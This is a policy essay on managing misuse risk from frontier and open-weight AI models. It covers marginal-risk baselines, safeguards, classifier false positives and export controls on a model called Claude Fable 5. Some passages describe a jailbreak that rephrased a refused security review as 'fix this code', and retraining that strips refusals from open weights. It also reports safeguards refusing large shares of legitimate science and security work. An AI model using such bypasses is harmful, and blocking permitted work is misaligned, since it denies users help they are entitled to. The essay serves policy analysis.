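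Reflection's other evidence compared Beam with 12 other open-weight models. Beam came eleventh of the 13 on two tests of multi-step biological work, but first on questions about handling human pathogens, with 61% against a reference score of 31% for human experts. All 13 models beat the experts' score, and four others were within about a point of Beam. A model that scores twice as high as experts can therefore count as a limited risk, because it is being compared with other models that do about as well.

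### A baseline that rises with every release

That reasoning is sound for a single release, but it is a problem when every developer reasons this way and each release becomes part of the next one's baseline.

In an invented example, the open-weight models already available lead to 100 harms a year. Five companies then release new models, one after another. Each release raises the yearly total by 10%, which the company releasing it considers acceptable.

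| Release | Harms a year | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | – | – |
| First | 110.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Second | 121.0 | 11.0 | 21.0 |
| Third | 133.1 | 12.1 | 33.1 |
| Fourth | 146.4 | 13.3 | 46.4 |
| Fifth | 161.1 | 14.6 | 61.1 |

Together the five releases add 61% to the harm, although each passed the same test. After eight such releases, the harm would have more than doubled. If the companies had measured each release against the original level of 100 instead, the second would have failed.

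The fifth company can honestly and correctly say that holding back would prevent only 14.6 harms, and that it would prevent none if a rival were about to publish a similar model. The total of 61 matters only to someone who can influence all five companies, such as a government or an industry body.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that small increases can compound and recommends that developers periodically review whether the trend has changed their threshold for release. A company that reviewed only its own models would miss four of the five increases, because they come from other companies.

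A permanent baseline would also be wrong, because a model that was once dangerous may become tolerable if hospitals improve their defences. A rule that ignored this would restrict releases for no benefit. Developers could report both the increase in risk over models available now and the increase over models available on a fixed date, and change that date only when someone has shown that defences have improved.

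Comparing a release with rival models can also let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Once Moonshot had published it, the next developer could say that a model with equally weak safeguards was no worse than what was already available.

### Safeguards that can survive release

The most promising safeguard for an open-weight model is to keep dangerous material out of its training data. If a model never learned how to handle a pathogen, an attacker cannot recover that knowledge by removing its refusals. Z.AI and Concordia AI consider this one of the most durable defences, and cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful retraining without losing performance on unrelated tasks.

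Casper and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether filtering training data works. It greatly reduced some models' knowledge of dangerous biology, but one attempt with OpenAI's gpt-oss did not work. Filtering seems to work better when developers remove a whole scientific field than a narrow topic. It can take less than 1% of the computing needed for training, but the method that achieved this also removed many harmless documents. Developers may discover a filtering mistake only after a long and expensive training run.

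Filtering also affects legitimate and malicious users alike. A vaccine researcher loses the same knowledge as a terrorist, and either can restore some of it by giving the model relevant documents. The loss is acceptable if few legitimate users need the material and those who do can get vetted access to a closed model. Those conditions plausibly hold for detailed work with dangerous pathogens, but are much less likely to hold for hacking, where defenders need to understand the same flaws as attackers. Casper and colleagues treat the usefulness of filtering for hacking as an open question.

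Reflection's own practice shows that this work is at an early stage. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes removing personal data, sexual content and some material on offensive hacking from the training data, but it postpones filters designed for individual kinds of harm until future models.

Developers can also try to train a model so that its safeguards are hard to remove. Researchers have broken many of these methods with little effort, and Casper and colleagues argue that enough retraining can undo any of them. The realistic aim is to make removal require substantial resources. That would stop some attackers, but it would do little once a well-funded group had removed the safeguards and shared the modified model.

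Because safeguards can fail, developers should also test versions of a model that they have modified themselves. Ordinary tests measure only what a model does as released, but an attacker cares about what it can do after modification. OpenAI researchers have adapted an open-weight model for biological and cyber misuse and compared it with other open and closed models. Someone with more money or better data than the testers might still get further. Even so, such a test would address the main doubt about the Beam trial much better than another comparison of unmodified models.

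Staged release gives developers a chance to act on what they learn before publishing a model's weights. Z.AI gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 first, then opened it to more users through a service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. If the partners had found a serious danger, the company could still have stopped the release. Z.AI presents this as a good example in a framework it helped write, so an outside account of what the partners found would be more persuasive. GLM-5.3 was later used to turn Firefox's fixes into attacks, an ability that staging did not remove from the published weights.

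After release, the sites that host models can remove altered versions and check who downloads the most dangerous ones. These measures mostly deter casual users, because people who already have a copy can share it elsewhere. Deterring casual users is still useful against harms that need no expertise, such as fake sexual images.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes the strictest checks for open releases that surpass the best closed models, and much lighter ones for models well below the frontier. This is a sensibly precise approach to hacking and biology, where danger tends to grow with a model's ability, and it would spare most small developers the strictest checks. It does not work for sexual images, because even old and modest image models can already produce harmful ones. Image models of every size need a separate rule, which should start by requiring developers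 to keep sexual material involving children out of the training data.

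## How well safeguards separate harmful from legitimate requests

A law can require AI companies to block hackers without blocking security researchers, but it will be no more precise than the companies' methods for telling the two apart. Those methods work only when people use a model through the developer's service, so someone who runs published weights on their own computer can avoid all of them.

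### What the safeguards have to go on

Developers rely mainly on four safeguards, which use different information about the person asking.

| Safeguard | What it does | Information it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The model declines the request | The conversation |
| Classifier | A separate filter blocks the request or the answer | The request and the answer |
| Account monitoring | Software and analysts look for misuse over time | An account's past requests, and sometimes evidence of a real attack |
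| Verified access | The company relaxes its safeguards for people it has vetted | Identity, employer and stated purpose |

A request to find the security flaws in a piece of code reads the same whether the user wrote the code or wants to attack the company that wrote it. Refusals and classifiers therefore often can't reliably tell the two apart. Monitoring can use much more evidence, because an account may have made hundreds of requests, but it requires storing those requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that it would keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic.

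In *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, Kovacs (2026) reports that an alternative entered public testing in November. Customers keep the conversations in their own cloud storage, and Anthropic's automated checks run there. By default, the customer does any human review. This should work well against a rogue employee, but less well if the company itself is misusing the model.

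Developers can also use one safeguard to adjust another. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as high risk. Most users avoid this stricter treatment, but a security researcher's ordinary work can resemble an attacker's, and a researcher flagged by mistake will have even more requests refused.

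### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its classifiers screen for risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told about the switch.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) divides requests about computer security into three bands. Benign requests include ordinary debugging. Ambiguous requests, such as finding vulnerabilities, clearly concern security but could be defensive. Harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, are plainly dangerous. Anthropic's classifiers aim to block the ambiguous and harmful bands. They also block some requests that are probably benign but close to the boundary, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin". The company made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

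Lowering the level of suspicion at which a classifier blocks requests catches more attackers, because some harmful requests look almost innocent. But it also blocks more innocent requests that look slightly suspicious, because the classifier can't distinguish them from harmful requests that look equally suspicious. Moving the threshold can therefore reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the developer needs a better classifier or more information about the user.

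A week before the launch, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for such a release. It said that making safeguards both strong and precise was "a major challenge". The wide margin allowed Anthropic to release the model with strong safeguards before it had precise ones.

The safeguards seem strong. People competing for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours trying to get round them, and none found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that makes it engage in a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief early test, though.

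Amazon researchers then found a narrower jailbreak, which prompted a US government order that took Fable 5 offline until 1 July. Their technique led the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic retrained the classifier, which now blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only this technique, not misuse in general. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

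Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that all eight models it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outsiders can check it because many of the models are public. If the result is right, the retraining did little to hinder attackers, who could use another model, and it made Fable 5 worse for programmers who had never heard of the technique.

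### Rating the failures

When the Amazon report arrived, companies and governments had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since published a draft scale for hacking, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on four counts:

1. **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
2. **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
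3. **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
4. **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores.

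Adding the scores can give the same total to two techniques that few people would consider equally worrying. A technique that gives experts severe new powers, but is narrow, laborious and secret, could score 4 for capability gain and 0 for the rest. A technique that scores 1 on every count would have the same total. The draft partly deals with this by letting assessors raise the level if one output is dangerous enough by itself, but they can never lower it.

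Anthropic's own example shows how much a jailbreak's severity rating depends on the baseline. Log4Shell was a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have been rated severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner can detect the flaw. The lower score makes sense for Log4Shell, since people have had years to repair it. But a rating can also drop without anyone becoming safer. When developers of open-weight models compare a release with its rivals, for example, the capability gain can fall to zero because other companies have released equally dangerous models.

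### Why rare misuse produces many false alarms

When misuse is rare, most of the requests that even a very accurate classifier blocks will be legitimate. In a hypothetical example, a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 1% of the legitimate ones. That amounts to 99 harmful requests and about 100,000 legitimate ones, so about one blocked request in 1,000 is harmful. For at least half of the blocked requests to be harmful, the classifier would have to block no more than about one in 100,000 legitimate requests.

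The next table adds a narrower and a wider safety margin to the example.

| Safety margin | Harmful requests stopped | Legitimate requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 90 | 10,000 |
| Medium | 99 | 100,000 |
| Wide | 100 | 500,000 |

Widening the margin from narrow to medium stops nine more harmful requests and blocks 10,000 more legitimate requests for each one stopped. Widening it from medium to wide stops only one more harmful request and blocks another 400,000 legitimate ones. A developer that insists on stopping every harmful request will block the most legitimate requests per harmful one when stopping the last few. This may be reasonable if one of those few could lead to a pandemic, but hardly if it would lead to a defaced website.

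With the medium margin, the classifier does more good than harm if a harmful request does at least 1,010 times as much damage as a legitimate one does good. That assumes a blocked user gets nothing, but Fable 5's blocked users get an answer from a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI in June 2026, reports that on a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of those it handled itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on those the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The two sets of tasks were different, so they can only be compared roughly, but the results suggest that diverted users lose about a quarter of the benefit. If so, the break-even ratio falls from 1,010 to about 250.

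A second check can also help if it uses new information. Suppose analysts review the history of every flagged account, clearing 99% of the legitimate users and keeping the flag on 99% of the harmful ones. About 1,000 legitimate requests and 98 harmful ones remain, so one in 11 is harmful, up from one in 1,000 before the review. A second classifier that read the same text would help much less, because it would tend to make the same mistakes as the first.

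Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. If the true figure was 4%, at least one session in 50 would have to be harmful for half of the interrupted sessions to be harmful. That seems very unlikely, so most of the interrupted sessions were probably legitimate.

The safeguards also interrupted some kinds of work more often than the average suggests. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18%, the second-best result. When the testers counted refusals as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. The safeguards must have intervened on more than a third of the questions, even though they came from an exam. Security specialists had similar trouble. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads a team of offensive security researchers at IBM, as saying that Fable rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading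 a blog post" if they had any connection with hacking.

### How Anthropic reduced the false alarms

At launch, Fable 5 diverted almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier. Staff then rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, described harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained it. In August, Anthropic reported that these changes had cut biology diversions by about 85%. People could now ask about their lab results or symptoms, and doctors could get more help with clinical work.

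Most of the original blocking in biology was unnecessary, in the sense that two months of work could remove it. It is less clear how much more misuse, if any, the new classifier misses. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it doesn't say how often.

Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained off limits. In these fields, legitimate and harmful work can be the same. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Better wording in a classifier's rules cannot separate requests to do such work for medicine from requests to do it for a weapon.

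In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* also reported that users of the company's programming tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from its hacking safeguards. Part of this reduction came from a policy change that allowed Fable 5.1 to find software vulnerabilities, but not to write exploits for them. Some requests that the classifier had correctly blocked in August were therefore legitimate in September. Interruptions can fall because a classifier has become more accurate or because its owner has become more permissive, and a regulator would need to know which.

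Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* correctly predicted in June that Anthropic would keep its aggressive approach even as it improved the filters. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude in November for easy ways to make a product more secure. Claude found a simple oversight that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Anthropic's own list of benign uses includes fixing simple vulnerabilities, so this was a false positive by the company's standards. The engineer points out that criminals don't need approval, because they can use open-weight models without safeguards.

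### Whether a model can be safe by itself

Long before Fable 5, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that no amount of training would solve the problem of separating harmful requests from legitimate ones, because the request often lacks the information needed to tell them apart. The malicious part of a phishing email may be the page it links to, which the model never receives. A model that refused to write such emails would therefore have to refuse ordinary business emails too.

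They apply the same reasoning to biology. Most questions a bioterrorist would ask are about general laboratory work, so a model that could not help a bioterrorist would have to refuse all requests for help with bioengineering. Fable 5 came close to doing this when it launched in June 2026. They conclude that the main defences should lie outside the model. They also favour monitoring accounts, partly because an analyst can sometimes compare an account's requests with an attack that has already happened.

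Narayanan and Kapoor name two exceptions to the argument, sexual images of children and copyrighted material that a model has memorised, which are a problem whatever the user does with them. They originally gave sexual images made without consent as an example, but a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the person pictured consented. They accepted the correction, and added that refusing to make any nude images is still a worthwhile trade-off, unlike refusing to write any email.

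That concession weakens their conclusion, because a developer does not need to know the context of each request if it can refuse the whole category without losing much of value. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, takes the more moderate position that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it.

Anthropic's later and more detailed rules for Fable 5 show how this works in practice. They replace the three bands with four categories:

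| Category | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Blocked |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Blocked until access controls improve |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Often allowed, but a large fraction blocked |
| Benign | Debugging, installing fixes, studying past attacks | Allowed, apart from mistakes |

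Some prohibited activities also have legitimate uses. Defenders, for example, sometimes practise evading detection software. Anthropic blocks these activities because they help attackers far more than defenders. For the high-risk category, it says the question that separates legitimate from harmful work is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" Narayanan and Kapoor make a very similar argument.

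Classifiers are much better at recognising a request's subject than its intention, so they are most precise where the subject nearly settles the intention. Suppose that 300 of the 10 million requests ask for working ransomware, 100 from criminals and 200 from researchers. A classifier that recognised the subject perfectly would block all 100 requests from criminals, along with 200 legitimate requests rather than 100,000. This approach does not work for requests to find flaws in code, because their subject does not settle the intention.

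### Access for verified users

Identity checks supply some of the missing context. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says that "risk isn't defined by the model alone" and also depends on the user. The company offers three levels of access, which *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates with two requests. When asked for code that demonstrates a published flaw, the standard model refuses, but verified defenders get the code. When asked to try the code on a live website, the model also refuses verified defenders, and only users of GPT-5.5-Cyber, who have passed stronger checks, get help.

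Verifying a user's identity does not establish what they will do. A penetration tester hired to break into one company may also want to attack another over a grudge, so OpenAI also monitors use and limits it to approved purposes. Criminals could steal a verified account, so the company requires stronger login protection. Identity checks may help less in biology, because a scientist in a secret weapons programme may have excellent credentials. The users in the five cases Anthropic published in September were working scientists.

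Anthropic's June release offered one underlying model at two levels of access. The public got Fable 5, while a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, which lacks the hacking safeguards. This is more precise than withholding the model from everyone, and it avoids giving the public the model's full abilities. But it also denies those abilities to many people whose work is legitimate.

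Biologists waited longest for access. In August, Anthropic still limited professional researchers in biology and chemistry to its weaker Opus models, apart from the first few participants in a new access programme. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company, which excludes independent scientists. Access also depended on nationality, and in September only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. By November, vetted security teams and life scientists could apply for the newest version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

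The application process can also deter legitimate users. Anthropic aims to answer applications to its programme for security professionals within seven business days, which is a long time if attackers are already exploiting a flaw. It generally requires participants to let it retain their data. Its identity check involves an official document and a selfie, which Anthropic says a contractor stores under Anthropic's instructions. A large security firm can easily handle all this, but a volunteer who maintains a small piece of open-source software may decide not to apply.

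These programmes also give AI companies power over other businesses. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) notes that security firms once competed mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic of Fable 5's restrictions who considers concentrating such capabilities "net negative for humanity". OpenAI says it would be neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and promises objective criteria. But the company still has to choose those criteria, and a defender it turns away may have no comparable model to use.

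Developers can help more defenders by sharing a model's results without giving access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service that uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer cannot tell Mythos 5 to write an exploit, so Anthropic has less need to judge the customer's intentions. The service could help a hospital's software supplier that would never qualify for direct access. But it works only for tasks that Anthropic or its partners have planned for, so a researcher investigating a new kind of attack would still need the model itself.

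## Laws that regulate the model

A developer can try to separate attackers from defenders by reading their requests and checking their documents, but lawmakers have to write their rules before anyone makes a request, and often before anyone has built the model. They therefore regulate by proxy, applying the law to an easily checked fact that tends to go with the danger. A minimum driving age works the same way. It excludes some careful teenagers and allows some reckless adults to drive, but checking a date of birth is much easier than judging someone's character.

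A proxy can also get worse after the law passes. A company can change how it trains a model to stay outside a rule, whereas nobody can change their date of birth to get a driving licence. Technical progress can also weaken the link between the proxy and the danger, even when nobody is trying to avoid the law.

### Compute thresholds

Laws on advanced AI often use training computation as a proxy for capability, because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (individual additions or multiplications). The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with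 fines.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. Developers above the threshold must publish information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

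Developers can estimate a model's total before they start training it:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about four more operations per parameter to work out how each one should change. The sizes in this table match models that Meta published in 2024.

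| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | EU threshold (10²⁵) | California threshold (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | Below | Below |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |

The 70-billion-parameter model would cross the EU threshold if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens. Nothing special happens to a model's abilities at that point, so the exact threshold is partly arbitrary.

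Distillation makes training compute a less reliable proxy, because a small model can learn from a large one's answers without repeating its training. Suppose the 405-billion-parameter model writes 2 trillion tokens of worked answers, and a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them. Writing the answers takes about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, and training the small model takes about 10²³. Even if regulators count both, the total is about a sixth of the EU threshold. This excludes the operations that trained the large model, although the small model's ability depends on them. Including them would put the small model over the threshold, along with every harmless model trained on the same answers.

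Longer reasoning has a similar effect. A 70-billion-parameter model uses roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If it first writes a million tokens of working, it uses about a thousand times as many and may solve problems it otherwise couldn't. Its legal status stays the same because its training computation hasn't changed. In the British persuasion experiments, extra computation during use helped Meta's 8-billion-parameter model match an earlier version of GPT-4o, although the small model's training computation is about one-fourteenth of the EU threshold.

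The threshold is still useful for finding new frontier models, since their developers generally use enormous amounts of computation. It is a much worse guide to what people can do a year later with a smaller model. It is almost useless against fake sexual images, because small image models can already produce them.

American export law briefly used the same proxy. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the rule exempted open-weight models. A company could therefore have published such weights for everyone without a licence, even though it would have needed one to send them privately to a single data centre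 abroad. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation.

### The order against Claude Fable 5

Thirteen months later, the same administration used export law to restrict two models by name.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary government review of frontier models |
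| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for foreign access, and Anthropic shuts off both models |
| 18 June | Four members of Congress ask the department for its evidence and criteria |
| 23 June | A customer with employees in Canada sues |
| 26 June | The department exempts certain trusted partners, for Mythos 5 only |
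| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the controls in a private letter to Anthropic's chief executive. He required a licence before any transfer of either model to any "foreign person", wherever located (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said the letter arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday and gave no specific details of the national security concern (quoted in Willison, 2026).

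The order took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. The two models stayed offline for 18 days.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department tell a company, by letter, that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

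That second rule concerns particular users in particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreigner. Nationality was a poor proxy for hostile intent, because the order cut off harmless users such as a Canadian accountant to stop a Russian intelligence officer, and would have let an American criminal keep access if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. Because checking was difficult in practice, the order ended up covering everyone.

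### How strong the evidence was

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Mayer Brown cites press reports that the method gave access to abilities such as finding previously unknown flaws and writing working attack code. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* describes something much milder. Katie Moussouris, the security specialist who founded the company, wrote it after reading the researchers' paper. She says the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. When Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues, they asked it to "fix this code" and turned its output, through several manual steps, into scripts that tested the repairs.

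Moussouris argued that defenders need this help, because they have to find a flaw, fix it and check that the fix works. She thought no developer could remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing flaws. She was partly right, since the classifier that Anthropic retrained to block the technique also interrupted harmless programming more often.

Anthropic found that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration of an attack, so an order to an American company could not have kept the ability from foreign spies. If the finding is right, the marginal risk from this technique was close to zero.

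Both accounts are connected to Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome and gave Moussouris the paper. She believed no other outside expert had read it. But her account is specific enough for the government to refute if it is wrong, and she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, the agency she was criticising.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, gave the government's best answer in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he told a House committee the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said CAISI, the department's testing body, carries out such assessments. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements can be true, because strong safeguards may still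 leave an unacceptable risk. But without a published assessment, outsiders can't tell whether officials knew of something worse than what the Amazon paper reported.

In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick about marginal risk. They asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether the department had tested them all against the same standard. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted, which matters because a company can't comply with a safety standard without knowing what it is.

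Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* also treats the lack of an explanation as a reason to suspect the government's motive. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and some people speculated that the government was singling the company out. The public evidence doesn't establish that, and publishing the criteria would have helped settle the question.

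Critics also warned of harm beyond the outage. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the order helped Chinese developers of open-weight models and showed foreign customers that Washington could switch off American AI. The second effect seems more lasting. Few companies would rebuild their software because of an 18-day outage, but some might avoid depending on a supplier that could lose the right to serve them overnight.

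### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Traditional export controls apply when something moves from one country to another. When a person in Toronto uses Fable 5, the weights stay on a server and only the answer crosses the border. American law also treats some domestic transfers as exports, so showing controlled technology to a foreigner in Chicago can count as exporting it to that person's home country.

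Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that an ordinary chat meets this test, because the user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and Mayer Brown notes that three of the department's advisory opinions had treated remote use of cloud software as outside the controls. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which would probably be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

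The government has a better argument based on distillation. If a rival can copy part of a model's ability by asking it millions of questions, access may amount to a slow transfer of technology. The essay replies that export law already exempts finished programs from the rule on transfers to foreigners inside the country, although engineers can sometimes work back from a program to its source code. The comparison is helpful but not conclusive, since distillation may be much easier than recovering source code. Even so, the danger comes from accounts that send enormous numbers of questions, and limiting those accounts would address it far more precisely than a rule based on users' nationality.

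The department lifted the controls a week after the customer sued, so a court no longer needed to decide the question immediately. Export lawyers still disagree about the principle. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the government's case that export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This is a good argument that some export control on AI is legitimate, but it does not explain why these controls had to cover every foreigner.

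### Intrusion software and encryption

Moussouris had seen export controls catch security researchers before. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 states to coordinate controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In 2013 its members added "intrusion software" to the controlled items, after reports that Western companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against their own citizens.

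The drafters tried to restrict commercial surveillance systems such as FinFisher, which its maker marketed to secret police, without restricting the attack code that security researchers exchange. They defined intrusion software as software that evades monitoring or defeats protections in order to take data or run instructions supplied from outside. They then controlled the products used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself.

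Just Security objected that this distinction would be hard to apply. A researcher testing a company's defences may install a rootkit, a hidden program that keeps control of a computer. The controls could cover software that installs or communicates with the rootkit, even though the researcher works for the computer's owner. The drafters had a narrow aim, but they described a technical function that both spies and defenders use.

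According to Korzak's *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* (2025), the US government proposed its version of the controls in 2015 and dropped it the same year, after companies and researchers complained that it would obstruct ordinary defensive work. In 2016 and 2017, American negotiators persuaded the other members to exempt disclosing flaws and responding to attacks. The United States adopted the amended controls in 2021, eight years after the original agreement.

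The controls also covered too little. Israel, which has a large spyware industry, is not a member, and a company can move its offices to a country with weaker rules. Export licences also do little to stop governments that misuse spyware themselves. The EU adopted the controls quickly, yet a parliamentary inquiry found in 2023 that several member states had used the Israeli spyware Pegasus in violation of EU law.

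The exemptions improved the controls by making them depend on what the person was doing as well as what the tool could do. Lutnick's second letter made a similar correction after two weeks by exempting trusted organisations and their foreign employees. Each correction came after the rule had affected defenders.

US export controls on encryption in the 1990s used a numerical proxy, much like a compute threshold. Companies could generally export encryption only if it used short keys, often of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1997 a graduate student using some 250 university computers found one such key in three and a half hours. The controls left foreign customers with weak protection but didn't stop determined users from getting strong encryption elsewhere. AI-Radar's *The recurring paradox* describes how supporters of the encryption program PGP printed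 its source code in a book that anyone could mail abroad, and how European programmers wrote equivalent programs.

The government dropped most of these limits in 2000, but software makers left the weakened keys in many products. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could make some browsers and websites fall back on those keys, so limits that had weakened security for foreigners still endangered Americans 15 years later.

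Encryption is a better precedent for open-weight models than for Fable 5, because people can copy open weights as freely as published software. Anthropic had kept the weights of Fable 5, and it withdrew the model within hours. Controls on closed models can therefore work where controls on published software could not, so the main objection to them is that they are too broad rather than that users will evade them.

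### Testing what a model can do

A capability test avoids some of these problems because it measures the dangerous ability itself. A compute threshold would miss a small distilled model that is excellent at hacking, but a capability test could still detect it.

The executive order of 2 June takes this approach. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered models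 where appropriate. That could give these organisations time to prepare before a model's general release, which they usually lack.

Participation is voluntary, and by the order's own terms, its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licences. Ten days later Lutnick demanded a licence under a different law. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's procedure. A company may reasonably conclude that refusing to participate is risky.

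OpenAI appears to have faced strong pressure even before the procedure existed. It first released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that the list was not public and that nobody could apply to join it. A small company that urgently needed to test its defences therefore had no way to request access.

The procedure is also secret. The order classifies the test, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is classified too. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) adds that the administration did not plan to publish the wider framework. Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, because developers could otherwise train a model to score low on them and attackers could learn which methods worry the government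 most. That reason does not apply to the appeals procedure or to the number of models the NSA has designated. Without such information, outsiders cannot judge how often the test makes mistakes.

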